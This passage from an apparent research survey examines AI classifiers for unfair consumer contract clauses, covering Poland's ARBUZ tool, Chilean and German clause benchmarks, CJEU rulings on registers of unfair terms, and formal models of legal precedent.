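UOKiK, the Polish consumer authority, has used an AI tool to search for abusive clauses since early 2023, according to Chambers' *AI is reviewing your contract templates online right now*, a note for businesses. The Polish research institute OPI PIB, which won a competition the authority launched in 2021, developed the tool, called ARBUZ. The project ran through 2022 and cost 1.45 million zlotys, according to OPI PIB's *Artificial Intelligence detects illegal clauses in agreements*.

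Piotr Adamczewski, a director at the authority, told an Internet Governance Forum panel that up to 50 employees had turned about 10,000 clauses already found unfair into structured entries (captions in IGF's *The use of AI in the public and private sectors*, 2022). For each clause, they marked which phrase was unfair and which was acceptable, and recorded the industry and the reason for the verdict. The reasons fill a gap in the public register, whose critics complained that its entries lacked them. The register alone could not have supplied 10,000 clauses, and Chambers confirms that the tool also learned from other sources.

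The competitors received part of this database and had 30 days to build a prototype. A jury of two officials and two outside experts compared the prototypes on accuracy and did not consider price. ARBUZ won, but that result doesn't show how many abusive clauses the tool misses or how many of its flags are wrong.

ARBUZ combines search with transformer models, the neural network family that includes BERT. A crawler collects standard contracts from the web, and officials can upload scanned ones, which the tool converts to text. Löffler and colleagues describe the central step as nearest-neighbor voting and report that the developers released a dataset of 24,000 Polish clauses labeled safe or abusive. The tool highlights suspicious passages and matches them with stored reasons. An official then confirms or rejects each flag, and the tool drafts the letter to the company.

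A flag has no legal force until UOKiK issues a decision, for which officials remain responsible. Only employees with special keys may confirm the tool's flags because, Adamczewski said, the database would soon become unusable if all 50 people who had worked on it could make such decisions. His remark implies that confirmed flags are added to the database. If so, an official who approves a wrong flag also adds a wrong example that the tool may compare with later clauses.

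Storing cases makes updates technically easy, but people still have to make them. In *Deploying AI-based tools*, Doering-Szyrszeń and Szafran (2025), both legal counsel at the authority, list continuous human training and supervision among the main challenges with ARBUZ. They also want staff to be able to change old entries as the law develops. Adamczewski said checking contract terms took his staff more time than any comparable task but was not especially challenging. A tool can save a lot of work on routine clauses even if it handles doubtful ones badly.

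### Finding abusive clauses in Chilean contracts

Chilean law allows a test of whether doubtful clauses are harder for programs, because it treats some abusive clauses more definitely than others. Löffler, Martínez Freile and Rey Pizarro (2025), in *Predicting potentially abusive clauses in Chilean terms of services*, used this feature of the law to annotate 50 contracts containing 5,209 clauses. The May 2026 study by Löffler and colleagues doubled the number of contracts to 100, with 10,029 clauses, and revised the categories. There are now 24, in three groups:

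- Nine illegal categories contradict an explicit legal rule, for example by changing which court may hear a dispute.
- Six dark categories cover terms that the law presumes abusive, such as a right to end the contract at the company's sole discretion. The company must prove that such a term is acceptable.
- Nine gray categories depend on a general standard of good faith and contractual balance, much like the EU's. One example is a term that makes consumers bear the cost of events outside the contract. Here the consumer must prove the abuse.

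Legal experts assigned the labels, as in CLAUDETTE. The researchers dropped clauses of fewer than seven words, which left 8,755, including 1,535 (17.5%) labeled potentially abusive. They used 70% for training, 10% for adjusting the models and 20% for testing. They split the data by clause, not by contract, so a test clause could closely resemble a training clause from the same contract, a problem CLAUDETTE's tests avoided.

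Detection means deciding whether a clause belongs to a given group. Sorting means assigning each clause in the group to one or more of the group's categories. The table gives macro-F1 for some representative systems. BETO is a Spanish version of BERT, and Qwen3 14b is a fairly small language model from Alibaba that can run on a local computer.

| System | Detect illegal | Detect dark | Detect gray | Sort illegal | Sort dark | Sort gray |
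|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based classifier | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Nearest-neighbor vote | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Fine-tuned BETO | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3 14b with retrieved cases | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.71 |

Fine-tuned models of the BERT type got the best detection scores, which were 0.83 for illegal clauses, 0.77 for dark ones and 0.72 for gray ones. The lawyers had expected this order. Each score averages the F1 on abusive clauses with the F1 on acceptable clauses, which are so common that every good system gets about 0.97 on them. The F1 on abusive clauses alone falls more steeply, from roughly 0.69 for illegal to 0.57 for dark and 0.47 for gray.

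The decline does not show up in accuracy, which was 94% or 95% for the best system in all three groups. One large fine-tuned model had 94% accuracy on gray clauses and a macro-F1 of 0.48, which is what a program would get by passing every clause.

Part of the difficulty with gray clauses comes from the gray test, which counts dark clauses as acceptable. A program must therefore separate gray clauses from dark ones as well as from harmless ones. The training data had almost as many gray clauses (411) as dark ones (424), so a shortage of examples doesn't explain why gray clauses were harder. Illegal clauses had more examples (551), which may explain part of their lead.

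The example clause shows how little separates dark from gray. In 2025, Löffler and colleagues treated changes without notice as dark and changes with a month's notice as gray, but conceded that a stricter reader might call both dark. In the 2026 scheme, dark covers arbitrary changes to which the consumer cannot meaningfully object, and gray covers changes without notice that leave the consumer no option but to stop using the service. "We may change these terms at any time" fits either description. If the annotators chose dark, a program that labels the clause gray loses points even though its answer is defensible.

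When the researchers merged the groups and asked only whether a clause was potentially abusive, that border no longer mattered. The best macro-F1 was 0.79, and simple nearest-neighbor voting reached 0.78. Qwen3 with retrieved cases scored 0.76, so for this broad question, having a language model read the neighbors gave no improvement over voting.

### Sorting the flagged clauses

Language models were more useful for sorting. Löffler and colleagues compared two kinds of prompt. A fixed prompt contained the same examples for every clause, with one, three or five from each category, chosen to vary in length. A retrieval prompt contained up to five examples that resembled the clause being sorted. The table shows the best macro-F1 that Qwen3 14b and OpenAI's much larger GPT 5.2 achieved with each kind of prompt.

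| Model and prompt | Illegal | Dark | Gray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14b, fixed examples | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3 14b, retrieved cases | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| GPT 5.2, fixed examples | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| GPT 5.2, retrieved cases | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

Retrieved cases worked better than fixed examples in every comparison except GPT 5.2 on dark clauses, where the two did about equally well. They also required far fewer examples, since a fixed prompt with five for each of nine categories has 45. With retrieved cases, the small model did as well as the large one. Choosing the most common label among the retrieved cases scored at most 0.48, 0.51 and 0.58 on the three groups, so the language models must have done more than copy that label.

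The order of difficulty is reversed in sorting, where the best scores were 0.56 for illegal clauses, 0.62 for dark and 0.71 for gray. The experts had already made the hard legal judgment that every clause in the gray sorting test was gray, so the programs only had to say which kind of gray clause it was. Many of the kinds have distinctive subjects, such as passing on personal data or making the consumer pay the company's legal costs, which a program can recognize without judging whether the term is fair. The higher gray score therefore does not mean that programs found good faith easier to judge than explicit rules.

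Rare categories also pull down the illegal score. The three rarest of the nine illegal categories had seven labels in total in the test set but determined a third of the macro-F1. Micro-F1, which pools all the labels so that common categories count for more, gives yet another order. The best micro-F1 scores were 0.74 for illegal, 0.81 for dark and 0.77 for gray. Sorting scores are therefore a poor guide to how hard a legal standard is to apply.

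Qwen3 missed 117 correct labels across the three groups while using the hybrid search. In 33 cases, the search found no example with the correct label. In the other 84, or 72%, the prompt contained such an example and the model still left the label out. Better search alone would not have fixed most of these errors, although a stored clause can share a label with the new one and still be a poor precedent for it.

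When only one or two of the retrieved clauses had the correct label and most shared a different one, the model often followed the majority. In other cases, a clause deserved two labels but the search found examples of only one, and the model got both wrong. A Disney subscription clause let the company raise its price and made customers pay for the company's errors. The search found no example of either problem, and the model adopted the labels of the irrelevant clauses it was shown, which concerned changing the terms and ending the contract.

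Asking the model to reason at length before answering did not help much. Its macro-F1 stayed at 0.55 on illegal clauses and rose from 0.54 to 0.57 on dark ones, but fell from 0.71 to 0.58 on gray ones. A test run took 20 to 26 minutes instead of one to three. Löffler and colleagues suggest that long reasoning may amplify the ambiguity of gray clauses. They did not test that explanation, and results from one small model are weak evidence about reasoning in general.

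### Fine-tuning compared with prompting

In the Chilean results, fine-tuned models did better at detection, and prompted models given retrieved cases did better at sorting. The advantage in sorting is small if the fine-tuned model is large enough. The best fine-tuned model, a large multilingual relative of BERT, averaged 0.59 over the three groups, compared with 0.61 for GPT 5.2 with retrieved cases.

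Accuracy depends more on the categories than on which of these methods is used. The same Qwen3 system that did poorly on the Chilean categories reached a macro-F1 of 0.95 when sorting clauses into CLAUDETTE's types, and plain voting reached 0.92. CLAUDETTE's eight types are broad and mostly concern different subjects, whereas several of the Chilean categories differ only in a legal detail.

Juttu and colleagues found a much bigger advantage for fine-tuning when they compared the two approaches on the CLAUDETTE data in October 2025. Fine-tuned BERT had an F1 of 0.89, while five OpenAI models, given a description of the unfair types but no examples, scored between 0.44 and 0.58. The OpenAI models found about 90% of the unfair clauses but also flagged many fair ones. The best of them, o3-mini, had a recall of 0.91 but a precision of only 0.43.

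Most of this gap seems to come from a difference in the test data. The researchers write that both approaches were tested on the same data, but BERT's accuracy, precision and recall are consistent with each other only if about half of its test clauses were unfair. The figures for o3-mini fit a test with 103 unfair clauses out of 942, or 11%. On that test it wrongly flagged 15% of the fair clauses. If half the clauses were unfair and its error rates stayed the same, its F1 would be about 0.88, almost equal to BERT's. If 11% were unfair, BERT's error rates would give it an F1 of about 0.63, compared with 0.58 for o3-mini. Fine-tuning may still have a small advantage, but this experiment can't establish one. OpenAI has also released much stronger models since then, so the scores for prompting are probably out of date.

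## When does a listed case settle one that is not listed?

A program that finds similar clauses still needs a rule for when a past verdict applies to a new clause, and so do courts. Poland's consumer authority, UOKiK, fined companies for using clauses that a court had rejected in other companies' contracts, and the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) eventually had to decide whether UOKiK could do this.

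### Fining a company for another company's clause

Until April 2016, under Polish law, a final judgment against a contract clause applied to third parties as soon as the clause entered the register. Another statute treated the use of a registered clause as a practice that harmed consumers collectively. It let the president of UOKiK fine a company up to 10% of its previous year's revenue, even for an unintentional breach. The Polish text of the CJEU's judgment, *Wyrok Trybunału (piąta izba)* (2016), quotes both provisions. Polish scholars disagreed about whether the "third parties" included other companies. According to *Extended legal effect of court rulings in unfair contract term cases* (2016), a post on a consumer-law blog, the dominant view in practice was that they did, and that the ban covered similar clauses as well as identical ones.

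In November 2011 UOKiK found that Biuro Partner, a travel company, was using clauses equivalent to ones registered after cases against other companies. It fined Biuro Partner 27,127 zlotys, or about €6,400. The company denied that the clauses were equivalent, lost in court in 2013 and appealed. The appeal court in Warsaw doubted that the system was compatible with EU law. In *Invitel* (2012), a Hungarian case, the CJEU had allowed a judgment against a company's clause to protect all of that company's customers, including those who took no part in the case. The Warsaw court asked the CJEU whether a judgment could also count against a different company.

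In the *ReJus Casebook Effective Justice in Consumer Protection*, a handbook for judges, Grochowski and Jozon distinguish between a verdict that works "for" all consumers and one that works "against" all businesses. They find the first fairly straightforward. In *Invitel*, the company bound by the verdict had been able to defend its clause in court. A verdict that works against all businesses can punish a company based on a trial in which it had no say.

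Henrik Saugmandsgaard Øe, the Advocate General in the case, thought EU law did not allow this. An Advocate General gives the CJEU an independent opinion, which the judges need not follow. He pointed out that the directive on unfair terms requires courts to consider all the circumstances and the rest of the contract, so they should assess each term case by case. The directive also lets a company prove that it negotiated a term individually with the customer. In his view, Biuro Partner never had a chance to present its arguments, because the court that reviewed the fine did not have to examine whether the clause was unfair. He also doubted that such a fast-growing register gave companies enough legal certainty.

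The CJEU disagreed in December 2016. It accepted that the register discouraged other companies from copying forbidden clauses, made the law more transparent, and spared the courts from trying similar clauses repeatedly. A country may therefore keep such a register and fine a company for using a term equivalent to an entry, even if the company took no part in the original case. But the company must be able to challenge in court both the finding that its clause is equivalent and the size of the fine. The judgment also requires the authority to keep the register clear and up to date, and to remove terms promptly once they no longer belong there.

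The Warsaw court and the European Commission had both objected that companies in Biuro Partner's position could not argue that their clauses were fair. The CJEU agreed that companies, like consumers, have a fundamental right to an effective remedy, but held that being able to contest the match between their clause and the listed one was enough. Its disagreement with the Advocate General was partly about the facts. The CJEU understood from the case file that Polish judges compared the substance and effects of the two clauses, and it left the Warsaw court to verify this. Another post on the same blog, *Effective judicial protection in unfair terms cases* (2016), reports that several Polish courts had said that examining the merits was not their job.

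The CJEU's judgment addresses only part of the objection. A company can argue that its clause differs from the registered one, but the judgment gives it no right to argue that the earlier court was wrong. *Effective judicial protection in unfair terms cases* notes that the CJEU did not explore what should happen if that court had made a mistake. Such mistakes are plausible because, as Oponowicz observed, some companies lost without defending themselves. One wrong entry in the register could then count against every company with an equivalent clause.

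The CJEU applied similar reasoning to an ordinary lawsuit in *mBank (Polish register of unlawful terms)* (2023). Two borrowers had a mortgage indexed to Swiss francs, which their contract required them to repay in zlotys at an exchange rate the bank set freely. The ruling allows national authorities to treat a term as unfair merely because its content is equivalent to that of a registered term. According to *Alternative terms on performance, average consumers... tune in to CJEU in mBank* (2023), a post on the same blog, a judge who relies on the register must warn the parties and let the company challenge the finding. The judge can therefore skip the usual inquiry into good faith and imbalance, but must still decide whether the two terms are equivalent.

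### What "equivalent" requires

According to the CJEU, a court that reviews a fine must go beyond a formal comparison of the two terms and decide whether, in all the circumstances of the case, they are "materially identical, having regard in particular to their harmful effects for consumers" (English text in FRA's *CJEU C-119/15 / Judgment*). Oponowicz imagines a company whose contract uses the same wording as a registered head-office court clause but exempts consumers from it in the next paragraph. The company would therefore have a good defense, because its clause doesn't do the same harm as the registered one.

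This standard is a problem for programs that compare texts, because cosine similarity is closer to the formal comparison that the CJEU considered insufficient. In the earlier nearest-neighbor example, a clause with 30 days' notice and a free exit had a similarity of 0.93 to a clause that offered neither. A similarity search can find entries worth comparing, but a person or another program still has to compare their effects.

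Some differences between contracts do not matter. The mBank contract had another term that let the borrowers repay directly in francs, which they could buy wherever they liked. The bank argued that this option removed the harm. The CJEU held that when a term is unfair because of how it makes consumers perform an obligation, offering a different way in another term does not make the first term fair. Otherwise, a company could count on customers not noticing or not understanding the better option. Oponowicz's exemption is different because it protects consumers without their having to choose anything.

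### What changed in 2016

The Polish parliament had replaced the system before the CJEU ruled on it. According to UOKiK, its decisions under the new rules bind only the company that used the clause but protect every consumer who signed a contract with that company containing the clause. The new system thus keeps the effect for consumers that the CJEU approved in *Invitel* and drops the effect against other companies. To prohibit the same clause in a second company's contracts, UOKiK has to make a new decision, which that company can appeal to a court that examines the merits.

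The old entries remained relevant after the reform, since the register stayed in place for another ten years and the mBank judgment came during that time. A register entry could legally settle the verdict on another company's equivalent clause, whereas a newer decision against one company is only evidence of what UOKiK would decide about the next, however similar the wording. A dataset that pools "unfair" labels from both sources hides this difference.

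Grochowski and Jozon describe a possible middle course. If a court reviews a clause in proceedings against a trade association, its verdict could bind every company the association represents, because the association was able to defend their interests.

### Comparing cases that are not copies

Equivalence deals with clauses that have the same content and effects as a listed one. Many new clauses are better for the consumer than a listed clause in some ways and worse in others. Researchers in AI and law have studied such comparisons since the 1980s, when Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley built HYPO, a program that generated arguments about American trade-secret cases. *HYPO'S Legacy*, by Bench-Capon, explains how the program worked and what followed from it.

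HYPO's designers observed that legally similar cases may have very different facts. In one line of American cases, courts treated a scaffold, an elevator, a bottle of aerated water and a coffee urn as relevantly similar to a car. All were dangerous, but not visibly. HYPO therefore compared cases by dimensions, which are legally relevant aspects that somebody has identified in the facts. A typical dimension runs from strongly favoring the plaintiff to strongly favoring the defendant. HYPO had 13 dimensions, but most cases used no more than four or five. CATO, a later program, simplified dimensions into factors, which are features that each favor one side.

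The program HYPO generated arguments for both sides of a case in three steps. In *USM v. Marson Fastener*, a dispute over the manufacture of rivets, it first cited *Space Aero v. Darling*, a similar case that the plaintiff had won. For the defendant, it then pointed out that USM, unlike the plaintiff in *Space Aero*, had disclosed its secrets to outsiders, and cited two cases that defendants had won. Finally, it tried to distinguish those two cases on the plaintiff's behalf.

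HYPO ranked cases more cautiously than a similarity score would. It treated one precedent as closer than another only if the first shared with the new case every dimension that the second did, and at least one more. *Space Aero* shared three dimensions with *USM*, and one of the defendant's cases, *Automated Systems*, shared two. But at least one of those two was not among the three, so HYPO ranked neither case above the other. Bench-Capon writes that the designers avoided nearest neighbors and other statistical methods because lawyers do not reason that way and because HYPO had only 33 cases to learn from.

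Dimensions are useful when a clause contains a number. The registered clause discussed earlier let a college expel students who were more than 60 days late with their fees. If nothing else differs, a 30-day limit is worse for students, so the entry is a strong argument that this limit is abusive too. The entry does not settle whether longer limits are abusive, although a court would probably treat 61 days the same way as 60.

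When several dimensions matter, precedents often agree at the extremes and conflict in the middle. American police normally need a warrant for a search, but they may search a car without one if the matter is urgent enough. Courts weigh the urgency against the owner's expectation of privacy. The police always need a warrant when there is little urgency, and they don't need one when the owner can expect very little privacy. Between these extremes, a court has to decide how much urgency outweighs how much privacy.

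### Results and reasons

The philosopher John Horty developed a formal account of when precedents compel a verdict, in works including "Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent" (2011). He distinguished two models. In one, the result model, a past verdict settles a new case if the new case is at least as strong for the side that won. Suppose a court held a change clause unfair because it let the company make changes without notice and gave customers no right to leave. The company's best argument was that the clause stated a reason for any change. The table compares new clauses with this precedent.

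| Clause | Factors for "unfair" | Factors for "fair" | Result model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent | no notice, no right to leave | stated reason | held unfair |
| A | no notice, no right to leave | none | must be unfair |
| B | no notice, no right to leave | stated reason, refund | not settled |
| C | no notice | stated reason | not settled |

Clause A has the same defects as the original clause and lacks its one redeeming feature, that it gave a reason. To uphold A, a court would have to think that giving a reason made the original clause worse. Clause B adds a refund for customers who lose out, which the earlier court did not have to consider. B may still be unfair, but the precedent does not require that verdict. Clause C gives customers the right to leave, which the original clause did not, so the company can argue that the lack of this right decided the earlier case.

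To state the rule formally, let U be the precedent's factors for "unfair" and F its factors for "fair", and let U′ and F′ be those of the new clause. A verdict of "unfair" carries over if

U ⊆ U′ and F′ ⊆ F

This means the new clause has every defect of the old one and no redeeming feature that the old one lacked. For a verdict of "fair", the same condition applies with U and F swapped.

The reason model also uses the court's explanation. Let Q be the set of defects that the court gave as its reason. By holding the clause unfair, the court ranked Q above all the redeeming features in that case. The condition for carrying the verdict over becomes

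Q ⊆ U′ and F′ ⊆ F

If the court relied only on the lack of notice, it decided that this defect outweighs a stated reason, so clause C must also be unfair. If the court relied on both defects together, Q is the same as U, the two models give the same result, and C remains open. Clause B is open either way, because no court has compared the defects with a refund.

A stated reason can therefore extend a precedent to more cases. Some entries in the Polish register omit the court's reason. A program given only the clause can then draw at most the conclusions that the result model allows, unless it guesses that reason.

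### Does more precedent settle the remaining cases?

In *Closing the Loop*, Heydari and Leowald (2026) use Horty's theory to argue that open texture may shrink as precedents accumulate. They propose a legal AI system in which a language model drafts an analysis in a formal language and a separate verifier program checks it. For rules such as filing deadlines, the verifier can guarantee that the answer follows from the formalized rules. For open-textured terms, it can guarantee only that the argument covers every required step and that the steps follow from one another. They suggest that these two kinds of law may converge as courts rank more reasons against each other.

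Hart's ban on vehicles in the park shows how a listed case can settle one that is not listed. Suppose a court holds that a moped is a vehicle because it has a motor and can reach speeds dangerous to pedestrians, even though people ride it for fun. The court has then ranked the danger above the recreational use. A later court must treat a motorized scooter the same way if it presents the same danger and recreation is the only argument for allowing it. A child's tricycle poses no such danger, so there is no reason to call it a vehicle. An ambulance raises a new consideration, its emergency function, so the court may decide either way, and its decision adds to the ranking for later cases.

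The argument is sound if the factors stay the same and courts neither contradict nor overrule earlier decisions. A new ruling can then settle more cases but cannot reopen a settled one. The change-clause example has two defects (no notice and no right to leave) and two redeeming features (a stated reason and a refund), which make 16 possible combinations. Under the result model, all 16 are open before the first ruling, even the clause with both defects and no redeeming feature, because only a precedent can settle a case. Three invented rulings would leave fewer combinations open, as follows.

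| Ruling | Combinations settled so far | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Both defects, with a stated reason: unfair | 2 | 14 |
| No notice, with a stated reason and a refund: fair | 4 | 12 |
| Both defects, with a stated reason and a refund: unfair | 6 | 10 |

Enough further rulings would settle all 16 combinations. But suppose a customer who has paid a year in advance then challenges a change, and the court accepts advance payment as a third factor for "unfair". The three old rulings settle 10 of the resulting 32 combinations, so the number of open ones rises from 10 to 22. Heydari and Leowald's ambulance has the same effect on a smaller scale. In practice, open texture shrinks only if courts settle combinations faster than new kinds of cases add factors. Someone could measure this by coding the factors in a few hundred real decisions and counting how many of those decisions earlier ones had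 already settled.

The number of decisions in a register is by itself a poor guide to how many unlisted cases they settle. A ruling on a clause with the same factors as an earlier one settles nothing new, so the hundreds of near-copies of the head-office court clause in the Polish register add little to its first few. The register also contains only verdicts of "unfair", and in both of Horty's models no number of such verdicts can establish that a clause is fair. Without the second ruling in the table, for example, the other two would settle four combinations, all as unfair.

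Even when a precedent settles a combination of factors, somebody has to decide which factors a new case has. In the park example, the scooter must be a vehicle only if it presents the same danger as the moped, but "speeds dangerous to pedestrians" is also open-textured, and a scooter that barely exceeds walking pace could be argued either way. The same problem arises with contracts. Suppose a new clause lets the company change its terms "for business reasons". The clause has the same factors as the precedent if that counts as a stated reason, and belongs with clause A if it is too vague to count. It must be unfair either way, so the doubt doesn't change the verdict. But if another court had upheld a clause because it stated a reason, the verdict on the new one could depend entirely on whether "business reasons" is specific enough.

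A verifier can check the step from factors to verdict, but Heydari and Leowald accept that people may still disagree about the premises. Replacing "is this unfair?" with "does this clause state a reason?" is still worthwhile, because the narrower question is often easier to answer. Courts must also decide which features count as factors, as the CJEU did when it held that the option to pay in francs could not keep mBank's exchange-rate term from being unfair. That ruling determined which factors to compare, so comparing factors could not have produced it.

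## How well do learned classifiers judge cases unlike those on the list?

Classifiers of unfair terms work fairly well on contracts from new companies and industries and in new languages, as long as the contracts contain familiar kinds of clauses. Researchers know much less about whether a classifier can recognize a kind of unfairness that was missing from its training data. New material can differ from the training data in four ways, listed here in rough order of difficulty.

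| Test | What the classifier has to judge |
|---|---|
| Sentence test | other clauses from the contracts it trained on |
| Contract test | contracts that it did not train on |
| Sector or language test | contracts from a new industry or in a new language |
| New-norm test | a kind of unfairness, or a body of law, for which it saw no verdicts |

Researchers usually report an F1 score whichever test they ran, so a reader has to check how they divided their data to tell which test it was. The Chilean researchers and Juttu and colleagues ran sentence tests, while CLAUDETTE used a contract test, leaving out one contract at a time. Anyone who wants to use a classifier to check future contracts needs results from at least a contract test.

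### Near-copies in the test set

For a sentence test, researchers pool the clauses from all their contracts and set some aside at random. But companies copy clauses from templates and from each other. *AGB-DE* (Braun and Matthes, 2024), a study of German consumer contracts, notes, for example, that liability clauses often come directly from boilerplate. A classifier can then get test clauses right because it memorized copies of them in training, as it could with the near-copies in the Polish register.

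Suppose a classifier finds 95% of the unfair clauses that have a near-copy in its training data, but only 60% of the others. If 60 of the 100 unfair clauses in a test have near-copies, it finds 57 of those and 24 of the other 40, so its recall is 81%. If only 20 have near-copies, it finds 19 of those and 48 of the other 80, so its recall falls to 67%.

Holding out whole contracts for testing keeps a clause repeated within one contract from appearing in both the training and test data, but two companies may still have used the same template. The higher score can still be accurate, because future contracts will contain boilerplate too, and remembering it is useful. The score is too high if the test set has more near-copies of training clauses than the contracts people later want to check. Researchers could avoid the problem by reporting recall separately for clauses with and without a near-copy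 in the training data. Nobody seems to have done this for unfair terms, so the size of the inflation is unknown.

Comparing published scores does not reveal this either. *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection* (Xu, Broda and colleagues, 2022) split an enlarged CLAUDETTE collection by contract to keep related sentences apart, with 40 contracts for training, 40 for development and 20 for testing. Its model, a version of BERT trained on legal texts, had an F1 of 0.80 on unfair clauses. The BERT model of Juttu and colleagues had the advantage of a split by sentence, yet its F1 would be only about 0.63 on test data with a similar share of unfair clauses. It was trained on a small selection in which half the clauses were unfair. Such training makes a model flag more clauses as unfair, which may have outweighed any help from near-copies.

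A better classifier could probably still improve on 0.80. Xu and colleagues report that two experts labeled ten additional contracts for the 2019 journal version of the CLAUDETTE study and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa (which discounts chance agreement) of 0.87.

### German clauses that need a legal judgment

Classifiers did much worse on AGB-DE, even though Braun and Matthes gave them only a sentence test. Five consumer lawyers from two German organizations assessed 3,764 clauses from 93 contracts. They marked 179 clauses (4.8%) as potentially void because they thought a consumer could successfully challenge them in court.

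Because void clauses were rare, Braun and Matthes also made a reduced dataset with at most 100 valid clauses per topic. This raised the share of void clauses in the test set from about 5% to 11%. The table shows the F1 on void clauses.

| System | Full dataset | Reduced dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned German BERT | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Fine-tuned German GPT-2 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Word-based classifier | 0.31 | 0.36 |
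| GPT-3.5, without training examples | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Fine-tuned multilingual RoBERTa | 0.00 | 0.15 |

The reduced dataset has about the same share of positive examples as CLAUDETTE, where Xu's model scored 0.80 on a harder test. The German models probably scored lower partly because they had far fewer void clauses to learn from. The German labels also require more judgment. In CLAUDETTE, every "contract by using" clause counts as potentially unfair, so a program only has to recognize the type. In AGB-DE, only about 6% of payment clauses and 9% of liability clauses are void, and a program has to work out what is wrong with those.

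An earlier result fits this explanation. *Automated Semantic Analysis, Legal Assessment, and Summarization of Standard Form Contracts* (Braun, 2021) reports an F1 of 0.89 for BERT fine-tuned on a smaller set of German clauses. Some types of clause in that set, such as automatic price increases for subscriptions, were always void.

The errors on AGB-DE came more from complicated sentences than from difficult law. The lawyers found liability clauses relatively easy to judge, because the German civil code explicitly forbids a company to exclude liability for injuries caused by its negligence. But no model detected more than a quarter of the void ones. In Chile, programs had detected breaches of explicit rules more easily than breaches of good faith. An explicit rule evidently helps less when the clause combines several inclusions and exclusions in one sentence.

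GPT-3.5 found 34 of the 37 void clauses in the reduced test set, but it also flagged 237 of the 308 valid ones. Its explanations often stated a correct rule that did not apply. For example, one clause sent disputes with merchants to the court at the seller's place of business. GPT-3.5 flagged it as unreasonable for consumers, although the clause did not apply to them. When Braun and Matthes told the model to imagine being a merchant's lawyer, it answered that the clause was probably valid. This suggests that the error came from misreading the clause rather than from a lack of legal knowledge. *ContractEval* (2025), which compared 19 language models on finding 41 types of clause in commercial contracts, also reports more errors on long clauses and rare types.

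These scores are now mainly of historical interest. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, used the 755 clauses of the full AGB-DE test set to study how the form of a question affects the answers of newer models, including GPT-4o. GPT-4o called 132 clauses void when asked to label each one "void" or "valid", but 283 when asked whether each one was void, yes or no.

Only 37 of those clauses were void according to the lawyers. Even if GPT-4o found all 37, its F1 could be no higher than 0.44 with the first question and 0.23 with the second:

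2 × 37 / (132 + 37) = 0.44

2 × 37 / (283 + 37) = 0.23

This is still an improvement on GPT-3.5, which must have flagged more than 500 of the same clauses, given the precision and recall that Braun and Matthes reported. On the Polish Abusive Clauses data, the yes-or-no question had the opposite effect. GPT-4o called 1,499 of 3,453 fragments abusive when it had to choose between "abusive" and "safe", but only 1,082 when it answered yes or no. The Polish question also replaced the legal term for "abusive" with an everyday word for abuse, which may explain the difference.

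There seem to be no published AGB-DE scores for 2026 models. Those models are much stronger than GPT-4o and probably better at reading sentences with several exceptions, so 0.54 is probably not the limit of what AI can do on these clauses.

### New industries

Jablonowska, Lagioia and colleagues (*Assessing the Cross-Market Generalization Capability of the CLAUDETTE System*, 2021) tested whether a classifier can judge contracts from an industry it was not trained on. They extended the CLAUDETTE collection to 142 contracts, then held out one industry at a time and trained a simple word-based classifier on the rest.

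| Industry held out | Contracts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 24 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Games | 18 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Finance | 21 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Travel | 8 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.68 |

In the original contract test, a single word-based classifier had a precision of 0.73, a recall of 0.83 and an F1 of 0.77. F1 therefore seems to fall by three to nine points in a new industry, mostly because precision falls. The comparison is rough, because the later study pooled all the clauses in an industry instead of averaging over contracts, and it added a ninth type of clause. The held-out industries were also not completely new to the classifier. For example, its training data included Google's general terms when it classified Google Pay's clauses, and Tripadvisor's terms when it classified clauses from travel companies.

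Some of the errors came from rules or practices specific to an industry. EU payment law limits how much customers can lose through unauthorized payments, so Transferwise's terms made them liable for only the first €50. The classifier flagged this protection because it resembled clauses that limit a company's liability. It also flagged Expedia's warning that airlines may change their prices without notice, although Expedia was describing what other companies might do. But it missed a clause in which Hexoskin, a maker of health-monitoring clothing, denied responsibility for health problems resulting from training programs.

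The ninth type covers clauses that make the privacy policy part of the contract. The classifier found only 38% of these in finance, which works out from the figures to three of eight. One or two clauses can therefore greatly change the score for a rare type in a single industry.

A new industry may also bring subjects that a classifier has no category for. In his 2021 thesis, Braun trained BERT to identify the topics of clauses in online shops' terms. Its F1 was 0.91 on shops but 0.43 on the terms of three German banks. Two thirds of the banks' 214 clauses concerned matters outside his list of topics, such as deposit protection and banking secrecy, and the model often assigned them a shop topic. The experiment did not test for unfairness, but a classifier that has learned nine types of unfair clause from online platforms could have a similar problem with a bank's terms, because some of the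 unfair clauses may belong to none of those types.

### New languages

The AGB-DE corpus cost about €110,000 to collect and annotate, so it would be useful to reuse English labels for contracts in other languages. Galassi, Lagioia and colleagues compared four ways to build a classifier for German, Italian and Polish in *Unfair clause detection in terms of service across multiple languages* (2024). They collected the terms of 50 services in each of these languages and in English, and had legal experts label them.

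- They trained a classifier on the experts' labels for the target language, which is the expensive option.
- They matched each English sentence with its counterpart in the other version of the contract and copied the label across.
- They translated the English training contracts by machine, kept the labels and trained a new classifier on the result.
- They kept the English classifier and translated each new contract into English before judging it.

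In every case they tested on contracts held out as a whole. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Method | German | Italian | Polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' labels in the target language | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Labels copied from English | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Training contracts translated by Google | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| New contracts translated into English by Google | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
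| New contracts translated into English by Opus-MT | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| New contracts translated into English by Joshua | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

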